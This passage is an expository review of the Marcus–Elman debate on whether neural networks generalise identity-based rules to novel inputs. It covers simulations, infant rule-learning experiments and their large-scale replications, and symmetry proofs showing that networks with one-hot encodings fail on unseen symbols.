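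Training the network on a word in other sentences did not help either. Marcus trained the simple recurrent network on "the bee sniffs the blicket" and similar sentences about flowers and tulips, but it still did not complete "a blicket is a" with *blicket*. He contrasted this with how people do on a puzzle in which W X H becomes H X W and H K X becomes X K H. People readily turn S O C into C O S, although none of its letters appears in the examples.

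In the reversal experiment, nothing in the input marked which task applied, so the network had to give up copying to reverse. A network in *Relations between Variables* had an extra input unit that marked the task. The network had to copy a four-digit binary number when the unit was on and invert it when the unit was off, changing 1110 to 0001, for example. After Marcus trained it to invert all 16 numbers and then to copy only those with a 0 in the fourth place, it could not copy 1111.

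The fourth output unit had the following to learn:

| Task | Fourth digit of input | Correct fourth digit of output | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert (extra unit off) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Invert (extra unit off) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Copy (extra unit on) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Copy (extra unit on) | 1 | 1 | no |

All four rows together are the reverse of "exclusive or", so they require hidden units. The three trained rows fit a much simpler function, "on only if both inputs are off". A single unit can compute that with a bias of 0.5 and two weights of −1, switching on when its sum is above 0. For the untrained row the sum is −1.5, further below the cut-off than for any trained row. A network that learns the simpler function will therefore confidently output 0 for the untrained row, and no training example contradicts that output.

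This result also raises a problem for the definition of the training space. In training, the fourth digit had sometimes been 1 and the extra unit had sometimes been on, but never both at once. Since each value had appeared in training, the test input lies inside the training space by Marcus's original definition. Marcus handles such cases by defining the training space separately for each function. The fourth digit had been 1 in inverting but never in copying, so the input is outside the training space for copying. This reasonably describes what the learner lacks, but it requires deciding what counts as one function, and "invert or copy, depending on the fifth input" could equally be a single function of five inputs.

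### "John blickets"

In another simulation, Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", "Bill loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan", and then gave it "John blickets", with a verb absent from its training sentences. At first the network responded as a person would, activating *Mary* and *Susan* to about 0.70 each, far above any other word. It could do this partly because one of those two names always came two words after *John* in the training sentences.

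In a second stage, Marcus trained the network on "John blickets Susan" but never on "John blickets Mary". The activation of *Susan* gradually rose and that of *Mary* gradually fell. Marcus objected that people would not become less willing to accept "John blickets Mary" after hearing "John blickets Susan". He concluded that the network had made the right prediction for the wrong reason. The output units for the two names had behaved alike only because their training had been nearly identical, and their activations diverged once their training differed.

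Marcus's comparison of the network with people is loose because he counts a weaker prediction as a lower judgement of grammaticality, and his simulation doesn't separate the two. Elman interpreted the network's outputs as estimates of how likely each word is to come next. Someone who had heard "John blickets Susan" fifty times, and no other ending, could reasonably expect *Susan* the next time and still find *Mary* perfectly grammatical.

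### Elman's reply

Marcus (1997), in *Extracting higher-level relationships in connectionist models*, had already called the success of Elman's network illusory. Elman replied at a 1998 symposium to which both men contributed. His paper, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, argued that "outside the training space" could mean two very different things: that an input has a feature the network has never encountered, or that a familiar input appears in an unfamiliar role.

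Elman largely accepted the facts about new features. A network trained on "exclusive or" with the values 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 1 also gives the right answers for infinitely many other pairs of values, but it has no sensible response to a third input. He did not regard this as a flaw, because animals have similar limits. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges. Adult Japanese speakers struggle to hear the difference between *r* and *l*, and humans cannot see infrared light, which pit vipers can detect.

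Elman added that giving the network the extra input from the start would not help because, he said, the weight from an unused input tends towards 0. Ordinary back-propagation actually leaves that weight at its initial value unless the designer adds weight decay, but the network fails to copy the new feature in either case.

The comparison with cats suits an untrained input unit better than the *blicket* test, because the cats' visual systems did not register the stripes properly, whereas people have no trouble hearing or reading *blicket*. Elman explained that infants and adults have far richer perceptual experience than a network, so an item that is new to them in an experiment usually consists of features they already know. He blamed the network's difficulty largely on one-hot encodings, which he called unrealistic. He had used them because they make the outputs easy to read as probabilities,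 and because he wanted to make learning harder by removing any similarity of form between words.

Elman also reported that his original sentence simulation gave similar results when he represented each word by a random pattern over many units. Marcus had cited an unpublished 1988 version with distributed encodings that still made many mistakes after five passes through 10,000 sentences. The two accounts can both be true, because Elman's evidence was that the hidden units grouped words into sensible categories. Marcus accepted that the 1988 network did this too, but criticised its predictions. Neither result shows a network copying a new word.

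Elman thought familiar words in unfamiliar roles were the more interesting problem, because children hear most words in only a few of their possible positions. He built an artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences, some so rare that a random sample would need about half a million sentences to include all 1,030. He found a sample of 1,000 sentences in which *boy* occurred as a subject but never as an object, and trained a simple recurrent network on it, using a one-hot encoding. He then tested whether the network would predict *boy* after "the girl talks to".

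After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network predicted other human nouns as the object of "talks to" much more strongly than *boy*. After 10,000, it predicted *boy* as well. Elman traced the change to the other sentences in which *boy* appeared. Like *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob*, it appeared as the subject of *eat* and *give* but never of *terrify* or *chase*, which take animals as subjects in this language. The network had come to represent the four nouns by similar patterns over its hidden units, so what it learned about the objects of "talks to" from the other three carried over to *boy*.

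After 10,000 trials, the network correctly predicted *boy* as an object, but with much more training it stopped doing so. Elman considered this change sensible, since some gaps in a language are real: English allows "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice". A learner who has heard a common word very often, but never in a certain position, has some reason to think that it doesn't belong there. In this simulation, however, the grammar did allow *boy* as an object, and the word was missing from that position only by chance in the sampling. If the extra training repeated the same 1,000 sentences, it provided no new evidence that the gap was real.

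Marcus's "John blickets" network behaved similarly. It first extended a pattern to an unseen combination, then stopped doing so when training didn't confirm the pattern. Marcus saw this change as a defect, whereas Elman saw it as part of learning. The simulations alone can't settle who is right, because that depends on what people do with the same evidence.

Another of Elman's results depends less on when he stopped training. He trained 22 networks for the same number of steps, each on its own sample of between 20 and 5,000 sentences. Networks with larger samples made predictions that fitted the grammar better, although they saw each sentence fewer times. This was true even of six words that occurred equally often in every sample, so the networks must have learned about those words partly from others of the same kind. Like Marcus, Elman does not say how the results varied with the starting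 weights.

### Classes of words and copies of words

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus answers that Elman had "obscured the issues" by testing a function that is not one-to-one. Several words are correct after "the girl talks to", and the network can predict *boy* by treating it like the other human nouns. But only *blicket* is correct after "a blicket is a". If the network treats *blicket* like *rose* and *tulip*, it predicts the wrong word, because those are the words that have followed "is a" before.

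The two tasks also place different demands on the hidden units. If *cats* and *dogs* produce the same hidden pattern, the network can apply what it has learned about one to the other, but as Marcus pointed out, it can no longer recover which word it received. Similar patterns are less of a problem than identical ones, but to complete both "a rose is a" and "a tulip is a" correctly, a network must keep enough detail to distinguish the flowers. The similarity that produced Elman's result does not help with this copying task.

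Marcus also described Elman's example as lying within the training space. *Boy* had never been an object, so by the standard Marcus applied to reversing and copying, that depends on whether predicting an object is a different function from predicting a subject. His point about the one-to-one condition is stronger because it holds either way. Elman showed that a simple recurrent network with a one-hot encoding can use a familiar word in a new position, at least for part of its training. He did not show that such a network can copy a new word, and in his concession about new features he in effect admitted that it would not.

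That leaves his complaint about the encoding, which Hadley (2001) took further in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*. English speakers already know all the sounds and letters in *blicket*, so their success with it does not prove that they generalise outside their own training space. According to Hadley, Marcus's network could also predict *blicket* when the word was encoded as a pattern of features that had all occurred in the training nouns. Marcus rejected such encodings because they are ambiguous when several answers are possible. Hadley thought Marcus would then have to show that people do not use them either.

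Hadley nevertheless agreed with Marcus that people do not solve the problem by training a network on the examples, because they solve it too quickly. People find the pattern within seconds, even when it is as unfamiliar as "rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose", and can immediately supply the ending for *blicket*. He argued that useful changes in the connections between neurons take hours or days, so people must be combining skills that they already have. The argument depends on that estimate of how fast the brain can change. If the estimate is right, a network that starts from random weights and is trained only on the rose and tulip sentences is a poor model of a person hearing the same sentences, whether it succeeds or fails.

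## Do people generalise where these networks fail?

Marcus based his claim about how people do the even/odd task on what he called "informal testing". The adults he asked consistently answered 11111 with 11111, although every example he gave them ended in 0. He does not say how many people he asked, how he put the question or whether anyone answered 11110. Few readers will doubt the result, but adults have been copying digits since childhood, and a puzzle on paper prompts them to look for a rule. Their answers are therefore poor evidence of what they would learn from the examples alone.

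The letter-reversal puzzle, in which people turn S O C into C O S, has the same weakness. Marcus added that people can reverse a row of symbols that are not letters, such as an asterisk, an envelope and an arrow. This makes it less likely that they rely on practice with particular items. But even an unfamiliar symbol consists of familiar lines and curves, so Elman's objection about familiar features still applies.

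### Experiments on adults and young children

Marcus could also cite DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), who compared people with a network on linear, exponential and quadratic functions. The people extended each function beyond the range they had practised, but the network did not do so adequately. This comes closer to what Marcus's argument needs, because the people and the network faced the same problem. However, the experiments used continuous quantities, whereas Marcus's argument is about features that are either on or off.

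Much of Marcus's other evidence comes from language. Prasada and Pinker (1993) found that people add *-ed* to a new verb whether or not it resembles verbs they know. *Ploamphed* is as natural a past tense for *ploamph* as *plipped* is for *plip*, although only *plip* sounds like existing regular verbs. Irregular patterns do depend on resemblance, so *splang* for *spling* sounds better than *nast* for *nist* because *spling* is close to *sing* and *ring*. When Prasada and Pinker gave unusual verbs to Rumelhart and McClelland's network, it produced *fraced* for *slace* and *bro* for *ploanth*. Marcus thought that these verbs probably lay outside the network's training space, but Prasada and Pinker had not distinguished between verbs inside and outside it.

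*Relations between Variables* adds examples of reduplication, in which speakers repeat a word to change its meaning. In Indonesian, *buku* means "book" and *buku-buku* means "books". English speakers do something similar when they ask whether a friend is just shopping or "shopping-shopping". This everyday copying seems to work for any word, but Marcus offers it as an illustration, without an experiment on invented words.

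Hebrew words are built on roots made of consonants, and Marcus describes a constraint that adjacent consonants in a root must not be identical. In experiments, Berent and her colleagues found that speakers extend this constraint to invented roots. Judging a root acceptable or unacceptable has only two outcomes, so it is not one-to-one in Marcus's sense, but it is still relevant because it depends on whether two consonants are the same, whichever consonants they are. However, if an invented root uses ordinary Hebrew consonants, speakers have met all of them in other roots. A network with a unit for each consonant in each position would have trained those units too, so the invented root would be a new combination inside its training space.

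Tomasello and Olguin (1993) showed that children younger than 23 months who had heard a nonsense noun only as the subject of a sentence could then use it as an object. Marcus cited this as a generalisation that no child of that age could put into words. The finding doesn't distinguish children from networks, however, because Elman's network did much the same with *boy*.

Marcus did not claim that people generalise freely in every task. In an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan (1996), people pointed at targets on a screen with a computer mouse. They received feedback at only one or two locations, and the researchers had secretly altered it. People adjusted their pointing to compensate, most strongly at those locations and rapidly less with distance from them. Someone who had learned a general rule, such as "aim a little further left", would have applied it across the whole screen.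 Researchers therefore have to test how freely people generalise task by task.

### Two minutes of syllables

Some connectionists were willing to accept that conscious, step-by-step reasoning uses rules, and an adult solving a number puzzle may well be reasoning in that way. The infant experiments in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999) became so important to the debate because babies do not reason in that way.

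In the first experiment, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable strings. Some heard the pattern ABA, such as *ga ti ga*, and others heard ABB, such as *ga ti ti*. All the infants then heard 12 test strings made entirely of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Half had the pattern the infant had heard before, and half had the other one. The strings came from speakers next to flashing lights, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked at the light while each string played. They expected infants who had learned the pattern to look longer when a string broke it.

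Fifteen of the 16 infants attended longer to the inconsistent strings than to the consistent ones, and on average they attended 40 per cent longer. If each infant had been equally likely to favour either kind, at least 15 would have favoured the inconsistent strings in about one in 4,000 experiments.

In the first experiment, infants may have recognised the ABA strings by their consonants, which followed the pattern voiced, unvoiced, voiced. (The vocal cords vibrate for a voiced consonant such as *b* but not for an unvoiced one such as *p*.) To rule this out, the second experiment used only training syllables that began with voiced consonants, such as *le* and *di*, while the test strings contrasted voiced consonants with unvoiced ones, as in *ba* and *po*. Training therefore gave no information about how voiced and unvoiced consonants go together. Fifteen of 16 infants again preferred the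 inconsistent strings. The third experiment compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not succeed merely by noticing one. All 16 preferred the inconsistent strings.

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Marcus then gave the task to Elman's simple recurrent network. After training on ABA strings, the network did not predict *wo* after *wo fe*, whether it used one unit per syllable or units for phonetic features such as voicing.

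The network's test was harder than the infants'. The network had to supply the missing syllable, which is a one-to-one mapping, whereas the infants only had to react differently to two kinds of string. An infant could do that by telling "same" from "different", without working out which syllable came next.

### Models built to match the infants

Marcus counted at least nine network models of the experiment that appeared in less than a year. Most succeeded by changing the network's input, training or memory.

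Connectionist critics of the experiment first argued that the test syllables might share features with the training syllables other than the ones the experimenters had in mind. If some syllables were louder than others, an ABB string might be loud, soft, soft in both training and test, and an infant could learn that pattern without any rule about syllables. The same would hold if the infant registered only relative loudness, so that "very loud, loud, loud" and "medium, soft, soft" counted as the same pattern.

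The critics' more interesting proposal was that infants might directly register whether each syllable repeats the one before. An ABB string then becomes "different, same" and an AAB string becomes "same, different". With this encoding, the test strings contain nothing new and fall inside the training space, so ordinary statistical learning is enough. The critics added that a rule such as "the first item is the same as the third" also presupposes an ability to detect sameness, so learners of rules and learners of statistics would both need it. The method itself relies on infants reacting to novelty and repetition. The proposal does not explain how an infant, or a network, detects sameness for syllables it has never compared before.

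Seidenberg and Elman (1999) tried to train a simple recurrent network on the infants' task. The network encoded syllables by phonetic features and first learned to report whether successive syllables were the same. It could then learn one of the infants' patterns and extend it to new syllables. If the earlier training covered all the features in the test syllables, those syllables lay inside the network's training space, so the model fits the view that infants draw on months of listening.

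In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus answered that the teacher already contained the rule. The teacher was an outside program that compared each pair of syllables and gave a target of 1 if they matched and 0 if not, whereas the environment supplies the target when a network predicts the next word in a sentence. A nearly identical network without that program failed. The objection shows that the model is incomplete, since the model doesn't explain where an infant would get such a signal. But the program only supplied targets, and the network still had to find weights that produced them, so the objection doesn't show that the trained network contains the rule.

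The model's success depended on its starting weights, and Elman's version usually failed when Vilcu and Hadley rebuilt it. In his doctoral thesis, *Classicism vs. Eliminative Connectionism*, Vilcu (2005) examined the hidden units of eight such networks after each had read eight ABA and eight ABB test strings. He used a standard clustering procedure to divide each network's 16 hidden patterns into two groups. If a network had separated the two grammars clearly, one group would have been mostly ABA and the other mostly ABB. The best of the eight divisions put only ten of the 16 strings in the appropriate group, and even an arbitrary division would put at least eight there.

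Gasser and Colunga (1999) built the comparison into the network by giving it special units, each of which measured the similarity of two items in the string. They designed these units in advance to work for any pair. A network with such units can recognise ABA in syllables it has never received, but Marcus pointed out that the units do the same job as an instruction in a computer's processor. The network was supposed to work without a built-in operation of this kind.

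#### Syllables as numbers

Shultz (1999) instead changed the encoding. His network had three input units, one for each position in the string, and he represented each syllable by a number: 1 for *ga*, 3 for *li*, 7 for *ni*. The network learned to reproduce its input. Shultz measured how closely the output matched the input, expecting a better match for strings with the familiar pattern.

A simplified version shows why this works. It has three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, all linear and without biases, and it learns to reproduce a varied set of ABA strings exactly. Two hidden units let the outputs vary in only two independent ways, and the ABA strings use both, one for A and one for B. The first and third outputs are therefore equal for every input. This means the network reproduces 5, 2, 5 even if neither number occurred in training, but cannot reproduce 5, 2, 2, because its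 first and third numbers differ. ABA strings never contain such a difference, so the input weights that respond to it keep part of their random starting values. The seed therefore affects which wrong string comes out, but every seed produces an error.

Shultz's network can thus handle syllables it never received in training. Its encoding represents a new syllable as a new number on a trained unit, so no unit has untrained weights because it was inactive in training. Marcus replied that each input unit is a variable, such as "first syllable", and the number is its current value, as in his own copying network with a single weight. On that account, Shultz had shown how a network can implement an operation over variables rather than how it can do without one.

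Another drawback of the encoding is that it makes *ga* more similar to *li* than to *ni* and requires someone to assign a number to every possible syllable before the network can begin. Negishi (1999) used a modified simple recurrent network with two numbers for each syllable instead of one, and Marcus gave him the same answer.

#### Learning during the test

The model by Altmann and Dienes (1999) is the hardest for Marcus to classify as symbolic. They gave a simple recurrent network a second hidden layer, trained it on one set of syllables, and then froze the connections between the two hidden layers. During testing, the network could still adjust the weights leading from the new syllables. On the first trial, it could not predict how *wo fe* should continue. But after training on strings like *ga ta ga*, it learned *wo fe wo* faster than *wo fe fe*.

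Marcus suggested that this happens because the frozen connections preserve what the network has learned about the original syllables. If the new strings have the old pattern, the network only has to learn weights that make each new syllable activate the hidden units much as one of the old syllables did. If the pattern is different, it also has to learn new relationships, and the frozen connections make that harder. The network therefore trains the untrained units during the test and reuses the rest of what it has learned, rather than generalising to those units.

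Marcus conceded that the model arguably reproduces the original results, so he looked for a case where its predictions differed from a rule's. After ABA training, he let the network match *wo fe wo* to a familiar string and then compared *fe wo wo* with *fe wo fe*. The network favoured *fe wo wo*, apparently because *wo* had come last before. On this account, infants should look longer at *fe wo fe*. Marcus and Bandi Rao tested infants and found the opposite, as a rule about ABA would predict. This is the right kind of experiment because the two theories predict different outcomes, but the book does not report how many infants took part or how large the difference was.

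Christiansen and Curtin (1999) also used a model without a built-in variable, a simple recurrent network that encoded phonetic features and had an extra unit for the boundaries between words. At test it predicted the boundaries better in the inconsistent strings, which would explain why infants looked longer if they attend more when boundaries are easier to find. Marcus objected that this explanation requires infants to find boundaries in the test strings but not in the training strings, although the pauses lasted 250 milliseconds in both. He added that the difference might be noise, since Christiansen and Curtin had not tested it statistically.

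#### With and without a memory for syllables

Dominey and Ramus (2000) made the cleanest comparison, because they ran their model with and without a component that stored recent syllables and compared them with the current one. The model reproduced the infant results only with this component. Shastri and Chang (1999) built variables into their model. Its units for "first word" and "third word" fire in the same rhythm, which binds both to the same syllable.

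Marcus concluded from this that networks generalise freely if they have an operation that applies to every instance of a variable, and otherwise do not. His summary table is more tentative, with "probably yes" against four of the five successful models. The conclusion also depends on how he classifies the models. He counts Seidenberg and Elman's model among those with a built-in operation because of its teacher, although the network itself was ordinary.

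Vilcu later reran models by Elman, Shultz, Altmann and Dienes, Christiansen and Negishi. He found that a few could learn very simple patterns, but that all had serious problems with new input. The problems were worse with more complex grammars, such as those Gomez and Gerken (1999) had used with twelve-month-olds. He attributed this to the way the networks were trained, which kept them from learning the order of the items in a string. So even a network that passes the ABA test may not have a general ability to learn rules.

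### Attempts to repeat the infant experiment

Researchers built all these models to explain one experimental result, which has since become much less secure. Dozens of studies followed the 1999 paper, using tones, pictures and animal sounds as well as syllables. A 2019 meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 in the three original experiments. The later results also varied widely, with infants strongly preferring the new pattern in some studies and the familiar one in others.

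Geambaşu and colleagues then repeated the second of the original experiments as closely as they could in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (2022). They used the original recordings and method with 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked equally long whether the strings were consistent or inconsistent.

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger study by an international group. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, and the analysis included 650 of them. The researchers had fixed their methods and analysis in advance. Averaged over the 12 test trials, infants looked for 6.03 seconds at consistent strings and 6.07 seconds at inconsistent ones. The results are compatible with a difference of only about 3 per cent in either direction, compared with the 40 per cent difference in the first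 1999 experiment.

Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking made no detectable difference. Only one of the laboratories' 31 samples showed a significant effect, and it consisted of 15 infants. One laboratory accidentally played the training strings for four minutes instead of two, and its infants showed no effect either. Inattention does not seem to explain the null result, because looking times fell steadily over the trials, as they normally do when infants get used to a task. The study also seems to have been large enough, since the researchers had calculated beforehand that 400 infants would give them a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

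Visser and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 30, meaning the data were roughly 30 times more probable under a model with no effect than under one with an effect. It deserves less weight than the narrow range around zero, because a Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed in the second model. The analysis used a flat prior, under which enormous effects are as plausible as small ones, and this tends to favour the model with no effect.

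A defender of the original finding could point to the changes in materials. Visser and colleagues recorded a human speaker, chose sounds that are distinct in many languages, and gave every syllable nearly the same length, pitch and loudness. The 1999 syllables came from a speech synthesiser, included sounds specific to English, lasted from 217 to 415 milliseconds, and varied in intonation. This variation gives some support to the critics' suspicion that infants in 1999 had picked up an acoustic cue. But the Dutch infants heard the original recordings, cues included, and showed no preference.

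Neither replication tested a large group of English-learning seven-month-olds on the recordings from 1999. The Dutch infants in one study may not hear English syllables as American infants do. The larger study did not use the original recordings, and only 19 of its infants were seven-month-olds learning English and tested with the original method. Those 19 showed no effect. Still, it would be odd if an ability that Marcus considered basic to language appeared only in English-learning seven-month-olds who heard the 1999 recordings.

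*Brief Report*, a follow-up study, retested 86 infants from the large project after six months, when they were 11 to 18 months old. It found no evidence of rule learning at either age.

These results don't prove that infants can't learn the patterns, because the experiments measure a preference, and an infant may recognise a pattern without showing one. Preferences can also cancel out in the average if some infants prefer what is new and others what is familiar. The results varied little between laboratories, so whole laboratories probably didn't differ in this way, but infants within each laboratory could have. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review ten years of such projects in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* and conclude that infant research methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot resolve.

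The evidence is also better for something narrower than rule learning. In one study, newborns distinguished ABB strings from strings of three different syllables, but did not distinguish ABA strings from them. Some researchers therefore propose that humans have a specialised detector for immediate repetition. Such a detector would explain why ABB is often easier than ABA, and it would give a statistical learner the "same" and "different" signals that the critics had in mind. It would not by itself allow an infant to learn an arbitrary rule.

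Marcus's argument against the networks of the 1990s does not depend on the infant evidence. It requires only that people extend universal rules to new items, and adults clearly do, even if nobody measured this carefully on the even/odd task. Without the infant evidence, his stronger claim that the machinery for symbols is innate is harder to support, because adults have had years to learn how to copy, reverse and compare. The connectionists who built models to match the infants also have a problem, because a simple recurrent network that responds alike to new ABA and ABB strings now fits the infants' average looking times better than a model designed to tell them apart.

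## Can the failure be proved?

Marcus wrote that his paper proved something about a large class of networks, but he gave an informal argument about the weight-update rule, backed by simulations. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, agreed that the limitation was real but said that phrases such as "outside the training space" and "do not instantiate variables" were too loose to show whether a given algorithm had the limitation. Marcus had defined the training space for features that are on or off, but nobody had said exactly what it takes to instantiate a variable. Tupper and Shahriari replaced both phrases with an argument from symmetry. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, extended that argument to networks trained by gradient descent.

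The argument starts from a puzzle in which AA, GG, LL and MM are good words, AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones, and the task is to decide whether YY and YZ are good or bad. Most people would presumably call YY good and YZ bad, although neither Y nor Z appears in the examples. Tupper and Shahriari did not know of anyone who had run exactly this experiment, but they cite similar results with speech sounds.

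### A one-line proof

Write *D* for the training data, a list of words with their ratings (1 for good, 0 for bad). Write *L*(*D*, *w*) for the rating that a learner gives to the word *w* after training on *D*. Let τ be a transformation that turns words into words, for example by reversing their letters. Applying τ to the data means transforming every word and keeping its rating. The theorem has two conditions:

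1. τ(*D*) = *D*. Transforming the training data gives back the same data.
2. *L*(τ(*D*), τ(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*). If the training data and the test word are both transformed, the rating stays the same.

If both conditions hold, the learner gives *w* and τ(*w*) the same rating:

*L*(*D*, τ(*w*)) = *L*(τ(*D*), τ(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*)

The first equals sign replaces *D* with τ(*D*), which condition 1 allows, and the second is condition 2.

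Reversal is a simple example. If the training words are all doubled letters, such as AA and GG, reversing them changes nothing. A learner with no built-in preference for either position will then rate AB and BA alike, as expected when it has no evidence about either.

The puzzle needs a less obvious transformation, which only swaps Y and Z in the second position. It turns YY into YZ and AZ into AY, but AG stays AG. No training word has Y or Z in second position, so the transformation does not change the training data. Any learner that meets condition 2 therefore gives YY and YZ the same rating, and at least one of those ratings is wrong. Adding YA and ZG to the training data as bad words would not help, because the transformation does not change those words either.

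The proof now depends on whether the learner meets condition 2. A learner that checks whether the two letters match does not meet it, because swapping Y and Z in only one position turns matching pairs into mismatched ones. A fully connected network with a separate input unit for each letter in each position does meet it, but only statistically, because its weights start at random.

### Two runs with swapped weights

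With a one-hot encoding, a two-letter word needs 52 input units, 26 for each position. Suppose in one run a hidden unit starts with weights of 0.1 from the first-position Y unit, 0.3 from the second-position Y unit and −0.2 from the second-position Z unit. Its total input, excluding the bias, is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for YY and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for YZ.

A second run could use the same order of examples and the same starting weights, except that the second-position Y and Z units swap their weights to every hidden unit. This hidden unit would then receive −0.1 for YY and 0.4 for YZ. Training never activates the two swapped units, so it doesn't change their weights, and it changes all the others identically in both runs. If the original network ends up rating YY at 0.8 and YZ at 0.3, the second rates YY at 0.3 and YZ at 0.8.

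Random initialisation draws all these weights from the same distribution, so the two sets of starting weights are equally probable. Each run that scores YY above YZ is therefore matched by an equally probable run that scores YZ above YY by the same margin. A single run may well separate the two words correctly, but only by luck. At a cut-off of 0.5, each run that gets both words right is matched by one that gets both wrong, so at most half of all runs can get both right. A researcher could keep only the successful runs, but would have to know the answers for Y and Z to find them.

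Tupper and Shahriari proved that the ratings of YY and YZ are equal on average over runs. Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved the stronger result that the ratings are equal in distribution, meaning that for any number, YY's rating falls below it in the same proportion of runs as YZ's does. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) states this form of equality in the theorem itself and applies it to graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items as input.

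In the general proof, the input *w* enters the network only through the product *Cw*, where *C* is the table of first-layer weights. If a matrix *T* performs the transformation, feeding the network *Tw* has the same effect as feeding it *w* and replacing *C* with *CT*. Brugiapaglia and colleagues require *T* to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, as swaps, rotations and reflections do. They also require *C* and *CT* to have the same distribution before training, which is true if all the first-layer weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution centred on zero. They then show that each step of gradient descent keeps the original and transformed runs matched, so the runs stay matched after any number of steps. This also holds with weight decay, because an orthogonal matrix leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

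Starting all the first-layer weights at zero also satisfies these requirements, and the network then gives YY and YZ exactly the same rating in every run. Random starting weights only make the two ratings differ by chance, so some networks appear to have learned the rule.

### An error that training cannot remove

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for a wider family of tasks and quantified the error. They describe a task by templates, which are labelled strings of placeholders. The puzzle has two templates, αα with label 1 and αβ with label 0, where α and β stand for any two different symbols. Training uses some of the symbols and testing uses the rest.

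Their Lemma I.7 concerns any two strings made entirely of unseen symbols. Averaged over starting weights and training examples, a fully connected network gives both strings the same output, after any number of training steps and with any schedule of learning rates. The proof applies the swap twice:

1. Choose a rearrangement of the input units that turns the code for one string into the code for the other. For YY and YZ, this again means exchanging Y and Z in second position. It moves only units that belong to unseen symbols.
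2. Train one network normally and another with its inputs rearranged, using the same starting weights and examples. No example activates a unit that has moved, so the two networks finish with identical weights.
3. Rearranging the inputs is equivalent to rearranging the first-layer weights. Since these begin as independent draws from one normal distribution, the rearranged weights are as probable as the original ones, and training preserves this.
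4. The trained weights therefore have the same distribution before and after the rearrangement, and so do the outputs for the two strings.

Theorem I.2 turns this into a minimum error. Call the shared average output *a*. For labels 1 and 0, an output of exactly *a* would have a squared error of (1 − *a*)² on YY and *a*² on YZ. If *a* is 0.5, both errors are 0.25. Moving *a* in either direction reduces one error and raises the other above 0.25. For any two labels, the larger error is at least

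(difference between the labels)² / 4

With labels of +1 and −1, the minimum average squared error is 1. The actual error is usually higher because outputs vary around *a* from run to run, and this variance adds to the error. A network that ignored its input and always output 0, the midpoint between the labels, would reach the minimum, so on these strings training is no improvement over a constant answer.

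The minimum depends only on the labels, so adding examples, seen symbols, layers or training steps does not change it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that the result also holds for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The proof does not assume that the network is very wide or that its weights barely move. For very wide networks, the kernel formula also gives this result. With one-hot inputs, the kernel depends only on the number of positions in which two strings agree. Neither YY nor YZ agrees with any training word in any position, so the part of the formula that depends on the data is identical for both.

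The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The input consists of one-hot codes laid end to end, with separate weights for each position.
- The weights in each layer start as independent draws from the same normal distribution. This excludes a network that has already learned something about Y and Z from another task. It also excludes people, who have been reading both letters for years.
- The templates contain only placeholders. If the rule were "words ending in K are good and words ending in M are bad", the network could learn from the K and M units and might cope with a new first letter.
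- At least two templates have different labels, and there are at least as many unseen symbols as positions in the string.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues present the theorem as support for Marcus's criticism of older networks. They also prove that the transformer, the design behind current language models, can learn such template tasks, and conclude that his criticism does not apply to it.

### Letters whose codes overlap

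To test their prediction, Tupper and Shahriari trained networks with one, two or three hidden layers on the 24 doubled words from AA to XX, rated 1, and 48 random mismatched words from the same letters, rated 0. They repeated each experiment 40 times with different seeds. With a one-hot encoding and one hidden layer, the average score was near 1 for AA but about 0.3 for YY and ZZ. Mismatched words containing Y or Z scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, so the new doubled words scored no higher than the new mismatched ones. Adding hidden layers made no difference.

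Brugiapaglia and colleagues used the same design to compare three ways of encoding the letters. The first was the one-hot encoding. The second gave each letter a random list of 26 numbers, with the lists for any two letters at right angles. The third switched on three random units out of 26 for each letter, so different letters could share units. Their main experiment used gradient descent for 5,000 passes through the data. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020), an earlier version, used Adam for up to 500 passes. Both used 40 runs for each network and 256 units in each hidden layer.

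| Letter codes | Theorem covers gradient descent? | Theorem covers Adam? | Did YY and ZZ score above YZ and ZY? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | yes | yes | no |
| Random codes at right angles | yes | no | no |
| Three active units | no | no | yes, on average |

The random orthogonal codes are the most informative of the three. With one-hot encoding, the input units for Y and Z are never active during training, which is enough to explain the failure. With the random codes, as Brugiapaglia and colleagues point out, almost every input unit is active for every letter. The network still fails because Y and Z are orthogonal to all 24 training letters, and gradient descent does not change the weights' components in those two directions. Adam's separate step sizes break this exact symmetry, so the theorem no longer applies, but they did not help the network in the experiment.

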